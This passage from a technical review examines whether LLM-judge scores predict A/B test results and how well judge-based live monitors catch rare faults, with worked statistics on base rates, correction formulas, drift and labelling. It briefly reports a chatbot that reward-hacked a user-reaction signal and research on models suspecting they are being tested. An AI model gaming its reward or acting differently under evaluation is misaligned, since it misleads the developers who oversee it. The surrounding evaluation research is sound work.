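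The card-delivery judges detected large improvements without being exceptionally accurate. They ran on GPT-4.1-mini and, on the four faults with reported results, matched the majority verdict of three analysts 73–89% of the time.

### A shopping assistant and a strategy agent

*SkillChain* (Hu, Xu et al., 2026) describes an Alibaba shopping assistant that responds to users' photos. The system gives the assistant written instructions for each type of request, then revises them using feedback from an LLM judge and fixed rules. On 1,000 real queries, the latest round of revisions raised the average score given by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 65.2 to 72.2 out of 100.

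A one-week A/B test compared the same two versions, with about 80,000 daily users in the group that received the new one. The share of sessions in which people read to the end rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share of users who returned within seven days rose by 1.6 points. This is encouraging because the team had used the judge's feedback to write the revisions, so the higher score could have reflected only overfitting to the judge. But this is a single comparison, and if half of all changes helped users, a judge with no predictive ability would get the direction of one change right half the time.

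The team concludes that its judge underestimates improvements on open-ended tasks such as health questions and recipes. The judge's average score for these tasks rose by only 0.3 in the latest round, while people strongly preferred the final version. But they compared it with instructions written by hand, not with the version before the latest round, so both results may be right.

*A/B Agent* (2026) offers evidence from more than one change. An LLM agent proposed strategies for A/B tests using only information available before each test, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored the proposals. The overall score correlated at 0.67 with the online results, and the score for correctness alone correlated at 0.74. A strategy that helped would outscore one that hurt about 87% of the time. These figures are much better than the Upworthy result, but if the proposals covered several kinds of product change,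 part of the correlation could come from differences between the kinds.

### Scores trained on user behaviour

Training a reward model on what users do can bring its scores closer to product outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained one to predict whether a user would leave a "love" reaction on a chatbot's message. The team then used it to train two chatbots, giving this reward moderate weight in one and heavy weight in the other. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavy weight. The offline scores had correctly predicted which version would gain more.

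The chatbot with the heavy weight also showed visible reward hacking: it learned to earn reactions in ways the developers didn't want. The score correctly predicted the chosen outcome, but that outcome was an incomplete measure of quality.

Training on user behaviour doesn't prevent overfitting either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracks reward-model scores and A/B results over many versions of a social chatbot. When each new version was compared with the previous one, people preferred the new one 50.2–52.5% of the time. Reward models predicted 53.6–57.6%, so they got the direction right but overestimated the gains. One version looked like the best yet on user traffic, where it won 70.7% of comparisons (successful versions typically win 50–65%), but it won only 43.7% on internal traffic.

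The largest direct test comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared offline predictions with 489 results from 27 A/B experiments on a chat assistant. Their classifier, a fine-tuned language model, scores each assistant version's responses to 4,832 fixed test cases by estimating the chance that a user will start a new session within six hours. A formula then combines the change in score with three other facts known before the experiment, including whether the new model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

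The team fixed this formula and applied it to later experiments. The table shows 113 comparisons from eight of them, 68 of which had a statistically significant effect on engagement over seven days:

| Comparisons | Method | Predicted a direction | Right | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 in the same tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| 78 in the same tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |
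| 35 across tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| 35 across tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |

In the remaining cases where a method predicted a direction, the A/B test found no significant effect.

In comparisons across tiers, the classifier almost always predicted the wrong direction, and the formula corrected this by taking the tier into account. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, tier alone gave the right direction for 22 of the 23 significant effects, and the classifier got none right. Much of the formula's headline accuracy therefore comes from knowing which model is more capable, which a team can know without a judge. The classifier's reversed predictions also show how a score can fail when a change alters the style or behaviour of responses in ways the classifier's training data didn't cover.

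Comparisons within a tier are closer to ordinary product work, and the classifier alone was useful for them. It found 23 of the 33 significant effects and never predicted the opposite direction for any of them. Comparisons from the same experiment often share a control group, so the 23 successes are not all independent. The formula found only two more effects than the classifier, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

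Meta's five other offline evaluators, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, had lower F1 scores for predicting significant effects. On 157 results, Li and colleagues found that the five scored from 0% to 47%, compared with 55% for the classifier alone and 72% for its calibrated version. The classifier's lead over the best of the five was within the margin of error.

Longer conversations may make the scores more informative. When a simulated user continued each test conversation for three turns, F1 rose from 68% to 82% on 130 comparisons. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, F1 rose by 6.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

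All of this evidence concerns engagement. A user who comes back within six hours may be pleased with the assistant or may still have the same problem. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, a customer who has to contact support again counts as a failure. Before using a judge's score to predict an engagement measure, a company would need to check that the measure reflects something it wants.

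### When the same model gets opposite results

A product outcome also depends on parts of the product that the judge doesn't evaluate. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests code as programmers type. It replaced two models, one for completing the current line and one for editing nearby or distant code. The offline tests include programming problems checked by running the code, and recorded editing sessions in which an LLM judge scores suggestions that don't match a labelled example. The new model matched or beat the old editing model on nearly all of these tests. On one set of multi-line completions, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.

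In an A/B test of the model alone, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in their files after five minutes fell by 12%. After the team changed how the editor displays and times suggestions, users of the same model dismissed 10% fewer suggestions than with the old system, and the loss of retained code was no longer statistically significant. Both results for dismissals were only just significant, but a more direct comparison also supports the conclusion that the editor's behavior affects dismissals. With the model unchanged, stopping the editor from showing ignored suggestions again cut dismissals by 22%. An offline score for the model's edits would be the same with or without that change.

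The offline and online tests also used different baselines. The team compared the new model with the old editing model alone in the offline test, but with the editing and completion models together in the online test, which is a harder comparison. A higher offline score therefore didn't mean the new system was better than the one users already had.

The team ran full A/B tests on 20 candidate models and compared the results with five offline benchmarks. The correlations were mixed, and some had the opposite sign from what the team expected. The team treats these correlations as ideas to test further rather than as a reliable way to rank candidates.

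### Asking an LLM to predict the winner

A judge can try to predict the result of an A/B test directly instead of rating quality. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested this for Squoosh, which sells such predictions. For each of 330 tests, Gemini 3 Flash received screenshots of two versions of a web page and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won, with the order of the images varied. The tests came from an agency's library of real experiments on commercial sites.

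Always choosing the new version, called the variant, would be right about 75–85% of the time on libraries like this one, because agencies tend to collect successful tests. In this library, the variant had won 76% of the tests with a recorded winner. A vendor could therefore advertise 80% accuracy for a method that uses no information from the page and has a kappa of zero.

Gemini's kappa was 0.14, slightly better than chance, but 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. On the tests with significant results, kappa was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. The difference between 0.14 and 0.11 is far too small to support Dooskin's argument that higher agreement on unreliable labels shows the model and the agency share beliefs about good design.

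Agreement between judges is better evidence of shared beliefs than of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the real results at only about 0.2. Fifteen experienced practitioners who judged 50 significant tests also agreed with each other, at a kappa of 0.53, but were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A panel of judges or experts can therefore be unanimous and wrong, and adding members who share its beliefs won't help much.

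The judge did better when it was allowed to abstain. When it predicted a winner only if at least 80% of its votes agreed, it made a prediction on about half the tests, with a kappa of 0.31 on the significant ones. But the company had tried four thresholds on the same data. In a separate check on 109 tests, which required unanimous votes, the judge made only 33 predictions, with a kappa of −0.10. It got 25 of the 33 right, while always choosing the variant would have gotten 31 right. The improvement is therefore unconfirmed, though the sample is too small to rule out some real skill.

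Another approach is to have an LLM predict how users would respond. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* warns that treating these predictions as human data would make changes look less than half as effective as they are. If every effect shrank by the same proportion, the changes would still rank in the same order, but a team that releases only changes above a minimum benefit would reject many good ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) studies how to calibrate the predictions against human results, using 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline included a question and the other didn't.

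### What separates the successes from the failures?

The clearest difference between cases where judge scores predict product outcomes and cases where they don't is whether the judge measures something that directly affects the outcome. A support agent that mishandles a card replacement leaves the customer without a card, so counting such faults should help predict satisfaction, but a clear headline doesn't necessarily attract more clicks. Even a close match between what is measured and the outcome isn't enough. Meta's classifier was trained on return visits and still predicted the wrong direction of change when the model's tier changed.

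Large improvements are easier to predict when they remove faults that the judge can detect, as at Nubank. Most product changes are smaller, and the best evidence for these is Meta's result within a tier. It suggests that a score can be useful when the versions are similar and the score was trained on a related outcome. Calibrating against past A/B tests also helps, as long as the formula accounts for the kind of change. Using a larger model doesn't seem to fix a judge that measures the wrong thing, since Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted winners no better than Flash.

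The published successes may also make judges look better than they are, because companies have more reason to report a judge that worked. Only Meta tested a fixed method on a substantial number of later experiments, and its five other evaluators performed poorly.

A judge that can't replace A/B tests can still help choose which changes to test. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends this use and reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead it to release a successful change. If 12 of 100 proposed changes would help, and a judge approves 80% of those and 20% of the rest, it would approve about 27 changes, of which roughly 10 would help. The team would run 27 A/B tests instead of 100 and miss two or three improvements. If it released all 27 changes without testing them, about 17 or 18 would have no benefit or do harm.

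## Do judge benchmarks show how well a live monitor will work?

A judge that scores well on a benchmark can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags as faulty in live traffic, because faults are often much rarer there than in test sets. Its error rates can also change when users ask new things or a provider updates the model. Few published studies run the same judge on a benchmark and on labelled live traffic, so most of the evidence is about why the results would differ, not by how much.

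### When faults are rare

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. On a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and good answers, it is right on (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5% of them, and about 95% of its flags are correct. Now suppose it monitors 100,000 live answers, of which 0.5% are faulty:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 50 | 500 |
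| Good | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 flags, about 8%, are correct. The judge's error rates are the same as on the benchmark, but there are now 199 good answers for every faulty one, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces 11 wrong flags for each correct one. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, which rises to 95%.

If π is the share of answers that are faulty, the general formula is:

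$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

If 1.7% of cases were faulty, the rate of invented claims that *HalluPeer* found in real peer reviews, 24% of the same judge's flags would be correct. If 22% were faulty, the hallucination rate that *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates for a deployed finance chatbot, 83% of its flags would be correct. A team therefore needs a rough idea of its own fault rate before it can use a benchmark score to predict what share of a monitor's flags will be correct.

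A less useful monitor can also have higher benchmark accuracy. A judge with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 would score 97.5% on the balanced benchmark, but only 9% of its flags on this traffic would be correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995 would score 94.8%, and 47% of its flags would be correct. A team with few reviewers would probably prefer the second judge, unless missing a fault has very serious consequences.

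*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) makes this argument about safety classifiers, which must keep false alarms low to avoid blocking ordinary users. It compares an encoder, which outputs a score directly, with a model that reasons before giving a verdict. Their F1 scores were almost the same (82.2 and 82.1), even with 10% of the encoder's training labels deliberately corrupted. But when their thresholds were set so that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, the encoder caught 45% of harmful content and the reasoning model caught only 10%.

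Test sets drawn from real products can also have unrealistic fault rates. The moderation set in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) comes from a production workload, but it has 934 risky examples and 566 harmless ones. The team chose that mix to test risk detection and warns that it doesn't reflect natural traffic.

### Correcting the fault rate

A team that wants to track its fault rate can't simply use the share of answers flagged, which is 5.4% in the example when the true rate is 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from adding up the correct and incorrect flags. If p is the share of answers flagged, then:

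$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for π gives the corrected fault rate:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.05425 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00425 / 0.85 = 0.5%, which is the true rate.

When faults are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.94 but the team assumes 0.95. The judge flags 6.42% of answers, and the corrected estimate is 0.0142 / 0.85 = 1.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the specificity is 0.96 instead, the estimate is −0.7%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

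To estimate a 0.5% fault rate to within 0.25 percentage points, the team would need to know the judge's specificity to within about 0.2 points, which takes around 40,000 labelled good answers. It could get the same precision without the judge by having people label about 3,000 randomly chosen live answers. The larger labelling effort is worthwhile only if the team can reuse the result for a long time, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

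The correction works better for common events. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made the same criticism of a paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged, because false alarms and misses nearly cancel out at that rate. A one-point error in specificity would still move the corrected rate by about a point, but that matters much less at 20% than at 0.5%.

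The judge also has to be reasonably good. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by that number. The correction would have been meaningless for the panel at Meta whose verdicts on agent fault scored −0.02 in the first audit.

### Faults that nobody labels

Many teams have people review only the cases that a monitor flags. This shows how many flags are correct, but not the judge's sensitivity. In the example, reviewers would confirm 450 faults and never see the 50 that the judge missed. They would also confirm 450 if there were 4,500 faults and the judge caught a tenth of them.

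Checking a small sample of unflagged answers gives only a rough idea of how many faults the judge missed. The 50 missed faults are spread over 94,575 unflagged answers, or about one in 1,900. If a team checked 1,000 of these at random and found no faults, the rest could still plausibly contain around 280, which would put the judge's sensitivity at only 61%.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had this problem when they chose a judge for simulated safety tests in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). The judge rates how clearly a model says it suspects it is being tested. Of the 352 transcripts, 72 were flagged by at least one judge. One author rated 65 of those by hand, leaving out seven in languages the author couldn't assess. On those 65, the average of the scores from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the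 author's ratings, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4.

That is useful evidence for choosing between judges, but it applies only to transcripts that already looked suspicious. Nobody labelled the other 280, so the judges' sensitivity is unknown. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge this, though one of their comparisons counts all its unlabelled transcripts as not suspicious. The author also saw the judges' scores and reasons while rating the transcripts, which may have raised the agreement.

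The 22% estimate for the finance chatbot has a similar gap, although people did the flagging. Assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and found hallucinations in 224. If the same share of all 960 contained hallucinations, the rate across all 2,265 answers would be 21.9%. This assumes that the inspected errors were typical and that the 1,305 unmarked answers contained no hallucinations.

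In the extreme case, a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate reported no failures in 100 generated conversations, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true failure rate here, because a flagged rate of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less.

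The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded nearly all of these problems under brand voice. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the judge's scores and notes, so a judge with a better benchmark score would have made no difference.

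The exact rates may not apply to conversations with real customers, because the test conversations were generated to include many difficult situations. The human labels are also incomplete. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

### Consistent judges that miss violations

A monitor can be consistent and still wrong, like the judges that kept repeating position-biased verdicts on MT-Bench. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) separates consistency from the ability to detect violations in judges that check compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. For example, a judge that marks every response compliant is perfectly consistent but detects no violations.

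Dussert built a test set of 49 prompts and responses covering transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection. Each case has four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response admits its limitations. The judges were four small models that can run on a laptop. The table compares how often a judge's reasons supported its own verdicts, measured on a separate set of prompts, with how often its answers matched the labels:

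| Judge | Reasons support verdict | Answers match labels |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 91.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.6% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 51.5% |

Mistral was the most consistent of the four judges but the least accurate, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was also the same in all three orders in which Dussert asked the questions, so it would have looked like the best judge in a test of stability.

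The test set has only nine or ten cases per rule, too few to rank the judges on individual rules. Dussert puts the margin of error for one rule at around 30 points. All but four cases are in English, and experts have yet to validate the labels. The match rate counts missed violations and false alarms equally, so it doesn't show whether a judge is sensitive enough to serve as a compliance monitor.

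Assigning each rule to its best judge raised the match rate to 72.6%. But Dussert chose and tested the judges on the same 49 cases, which probably inflates the gain.

### Classifiers outside their benchmarks

Direct comparisons between benchmarks and live traffic are also scarce for content-moderation and hallucination classifiers, partly because of privacy. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, explains that contracts and privacy policies can stop people, and sometimes other models, from reading live inputs. A company under such restrictions can't label its traffic, so it can't check whether a classifier's benchmark error rates still hold there.

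Faulkner and colleagues ran three open-weight safety classifiers on 13 public datasets. On average, the classifiers missed 46–59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6–10% of harmless ones. At these error rates, if 0.5% of inputs were harmful, only 2–4% of flags would be correct.

The team then tried to predict, without labels from the new traffic, which of a classifier's decisions were wrong. It treated each dataset in turn as unseen production data and gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from the others. For the weakest classifier, Granite Guardian, GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether a decision was right or wrong 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every decision was correct. For Qwen3Guard, the best version of the method gained 11 points on average but helped on only six of the 13 datasets.

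Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better safety classifier than much smaller models. When the team replaced the text with a scrambled fingerprint to protect privacy, a small predictor trained on the fingerprints gained at most 3 points. All 13 datasets are public test sets, so the method still needs to be tested on real traffic.

*SIRF* (2026) reports live results for a content-risk classifier that has run for several months, but only as relative changes without margins of error. The classifier rechecks cases that an earlier model has flagged, so the results can't show how many risky cases the earlier model missed.

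For hallucinations, the closest evidence comes from comparing artificial errors with natural ones, which models made on their own. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four benchmarks. The detectors did far better on HaluEval, which has artificial errors, than on the three benchmarks with natural errors. On one of those three, F1 was 0.09–0.23 lower when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. A detector chosen for its HaluEval score could therefore do worse than expected in a product that answers from long documents.

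Classifiers also miss more dangerous actions in very long agent transcripts than tests on short transcripts suggest.

### Malformed verdicts and excluded records

A live monitor has to return a usable verdict on every record, including odd ones that a benchmark would leave out. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the retailer Lowe's that judges about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Its judges sometimes leave out a score, give one outside the allowed range or return text that software can't read. The pipeline reruns only these records, up to three times.

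At this volume, a failure rate of 1% would leave 500 records a day without a verdict on the first try. If failures are more common on long or unusual conversations, dropping the failed records would also distort the fault rate. The pipeline removes records with empty responses before judging, to keep data errors out of the quality scores. But the customer may have seen an empty response too, so a team needs to count these records separately.

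The pipeline's main result is an F1 score of 0.93, based on human labels for 12,980 records. This measures how well the judge identified what customers wanted and which products they meant, not how well it spotted bad answers. The judge also scores truthfulness and helpfulness, but Kumar M and colleagues leave checking how well those scores correlate with human ones to future work.

The labelled sample is balanced across categories, so it doesn't have the same mix of requests as live traffic. With only one human label per record, the team can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

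### When the traffic changes

An unchanged judge can become less accurate if the conversations change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift in *PromptOps*. They simulated it with conversations from online shops, in which people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each stream of 500 replies, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after the 214th. An automatic procedure rewrote the judge's prompt at set points, using the human scores up to then.

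The table shows the median results for GPT-5.4-nano on one type of stream, with a procedure that rewrites only the rubric:

| Replies | Average error (points) | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265, just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after one more rewrite | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after another rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

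These figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 when the traffic changed, while the rewritten prompt's error rose. The rewrites may have fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations, though the experiments don't establish the cause. If overfitting is the reason, a judge tuned to do very well on last month's traffic may degrade the most when the traffic changes.

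Kleinkop and colleagues tested 12 combinations of judge and rewriting procedure. All 12 lost some of their lead over the original prompt just after the change. By the end of the stream, all were ahead again, though ten led by less than before. The simulation supplied an accurate human score for every reply immediately, whereas a real team would have fewer labels and get them later.

Even a small drift in the judge's error rates can make a corrected fault rate badly wrong. In the earlier example, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 would make the corrected fault rate appear to triple. Unequal judge error can similarly distort a comparison between two product versions.

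### When the judge changes

Companies often use a judge through a provider's API, and the provider can update or withdraw the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 hosted models score 2,377 student essays. Average scores differed between the older and newer model in all five pairs compared, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. After a shift that large, a monitor that flags everything below a fixed score could raise far more or far fewer alarms, even if the product hadn't changed. One model also became unavailable partway through the study.

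Newer versions aren't always stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open-weight models on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and the evidence that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 was mixed. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals.

Mistral's written comments still differed between proposals, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Only its final score had become uninformative. The same model scored code reviews without this problem, so a general benchmark might not have revealed it.

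Re-scoring a fixed set of examples can reveal such changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that also checks whether the order of the scores has changed or most scores have become identical. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried it on two later pairs of models.

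A fixed set of examples also helps a team find out why its average score has fallen. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set with human labels. The product's quality doesn't affect those scores, so if they move, the judge has changed. In simulations, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores on both the product and the fixed examples, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

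A live monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on its statistical test. Li says teams commonly rerun an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. Because every rerun is another chance for a false alarm, this procedure raised one in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed. Li's method instead uses a test that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a set limit, however often the team checks the results.

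A team can't detect the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues studied by testing the judge on fixed examples. If customers start asking about a new product and the judge handles those questions badly, its scores on the old examples will stay the same. To notice the problem, the team needs human labels on recent conversations, including some that the monitor didn't flag.

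## How can a team test a judge for its own deployment?

The most informative test is to have people label a sample of the team's own traffic and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. This is expensive when faults are rare, because people must label many randomly chosen cases to find a few faults. Cheaper tests can reveal that a judge is inconsistent or reacts to irrelevant changes, but passing them doesn't prove that it catches the faults that matter to the product.

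### How many cases to label

The sample people label should match the judge's job. If the judge selects responses, people need to compare several candidates for the same prompt. If it gates releases, they should label answers from both the old and new versions of the system. If it monitors production, they should label live answers, including ones the judge didn't flag.

Monitors usually need the most labels, because a team can measure sensitivity only on true faults. If a judge catches a share s of n true faults, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about:

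$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 200 true faults and a sensitivity of 90%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 points either way. The table shows how many random cases people would have to label to find enough faults:

| True faults needed | Margin of error at 90% sensitivity | Cases to label if 0.5% are faulty | If 5% are faulty | If 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
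| 50 | 8 points | 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 6 points | 20,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 4 points | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 3 points | 80,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

At a minute per case, 40,000 labels would take one person about four months full-time. Measuring specificity takes much less work, because good answers are easy to find. With 500 good answers, a team could estimate a specificity of 95% to within 2 points. That is precise enough to reject a poor judge, but not to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when faults are rare.

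If the team uses the labelled cases to improve the judge's prompt, it needs a separate set to test the result.

### Targeted sampling

A team can reduce the work by labelling more of the answers that are likely to be faulty, then weighting each one by the number of answers it represents. Take the earlier example of 100,000 live answers with 500 faults, of which the judge flags 450. Suppose users complained about 4,575 of the unflagged answers, and 39 of the 50 missed faults are among those. A typical result might be:

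| Group | Answers | Labelled | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,425 | 1,085 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Not flagged, user complained | 4,575 | 1,525 | 13 | 3 | 39 |
| Not flagged, no complaint | 90,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 90 of 103 faults, or 87%. This is too low because the team labelled a third of the complaints but only a fifth of the flagged answers. Weighting raises the estimate to 450 / 489 = 92%, close to the true 90%.

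Finding no faults in a small sample of unflagged answers from the last group doesn't rule out many more faults there. There could still be about 180, which would put the judge's sensitivity at only 67%. To rule out more than 20, people would have to label about 13,500 answers from this group. That would bring the total to about 16,000 labels, less than half of what random sampling requires, but most would be for answers that nobody had reason to suspect.

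The weights are correct only if the team knows each answer's chance of selection. A set of memorable complaints can show what kinds of fault occur, but it can't give an unbiased estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

### Errors in the human labels

People who label responses make mistakes and disagree. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with answers written by financial professionals. The researchers collected three human grades for each of 1,200 model responses, 960 to these questions and 240 to mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Although the graders could see the reference answer, all three agreed on whether a response was correct only 54% of the time. The researchers dropped 14% of responses as too ambiguous to label. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a deployed judge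 would have to grade ambiguous responses too.

When faults are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make a judge's sensitivity look much lower than it is. Suppose people label 40,000 answers, 200 of them faulty, and are wrong 2% of the time. They correctly mark 196 faulty answers, but also mark 796 good answers as faulty. A perfect judge would flag only 196 of these 992 answers, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 20%.

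The team can reduce this error without having every answer labeled more than once. If a second person independently checks only the 992 answers labeled faulty, about 192 real faults and 16 sound answers mislabeled as faulty would remain, and the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity would rise to 92%. This adds only 2.5% to the number of labels. The second check would help less if both people tend to misjudge the same difficult answers, in which case the team may need to clarify its criteria first.

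### Giving the judge a reference answer

Reference answers can also make a judge more accurate. Krumdick and colleagues asked five models to grade the responses as correct or incorrect under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with an expert-written or corrected one. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human grades for three of the models, followed by GPT-4o's results on questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly itself:

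| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with the graders more than GPT-4o did without one. The reference helped GPT-4o most on questions it couldn't answer itself. These models date from 2024. Newer judges could probably answer more of the questions, but they may have the same weakness on questions too hard for them.

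Some of the improvement occurs because the graders used the same reference answers as the judge and had instructions to grade as if those answers were correct. A judge with the reference would therefore agree with the graders more often, even where the reference was wrong.

A reference answer needs to be correct to help a judge. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. It was 0.61 with GPT-4o's own human-checked answers and 0.69 with human-written references, so the checked answers provided about two thirds of the gain from human-written ones. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each finance question and answer, or around 160 hours for the whole set, so checking existing answers could save a lot of time. Skipping the check is risky, because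 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers they reviewed in MT-Bench were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

Like rubrics written for particular conversations, reference answers suit a fixed test set but not live traffic.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

A team that only needs the average quality of each version of its product can manage with far fewer labels. Causal Judge Evaluation, the method of Landesberg and Narayan, corrects a cheap judge's scores using a small labelled sample. It has four steps:

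1. The judge scores every answer from a baseline system. People, or a more trusted but expensive measure, label a random sample of those answers, typically 5–25%.
2. A program fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels and never falls as the score rises. Suppose answers scored 60, 70 and 80 have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, with equal numbers at each score. The curve assigns 0.5 to the first group and 0.65, the average of 0.7 and 0.6, to the other two. The recommended version also takes response length into account, since judges often favour longer answers.
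3. For each new system, people label another 50–200 answers. If the labels are higher or lower than the curve predicts on average, by more than chance would explain, the curve doesn't hold for that system. The team then fits a new curve or declines to report a score.
4. The program calculates a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the curve. It draws 2,000 random resamples of the prompts, refits the curve on each and measures how much the result varies.

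The estimate itself adds a correction to the average prediction:

$$\text{quality} = \text{average prediction} + \text{average of (label} - \text{prediction)}$$

The second average covers only labelled answers, and each prediction in it comes from a curve fitted without that answer.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people. The five systems were four ordinary Llama setups, one of them the baseline, and the deliberately unhelpful system. The table averages results over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers:

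| | Raw judge scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 91% | 94% |
| Typical error in a system's score, from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true score | 0% | about 95% |

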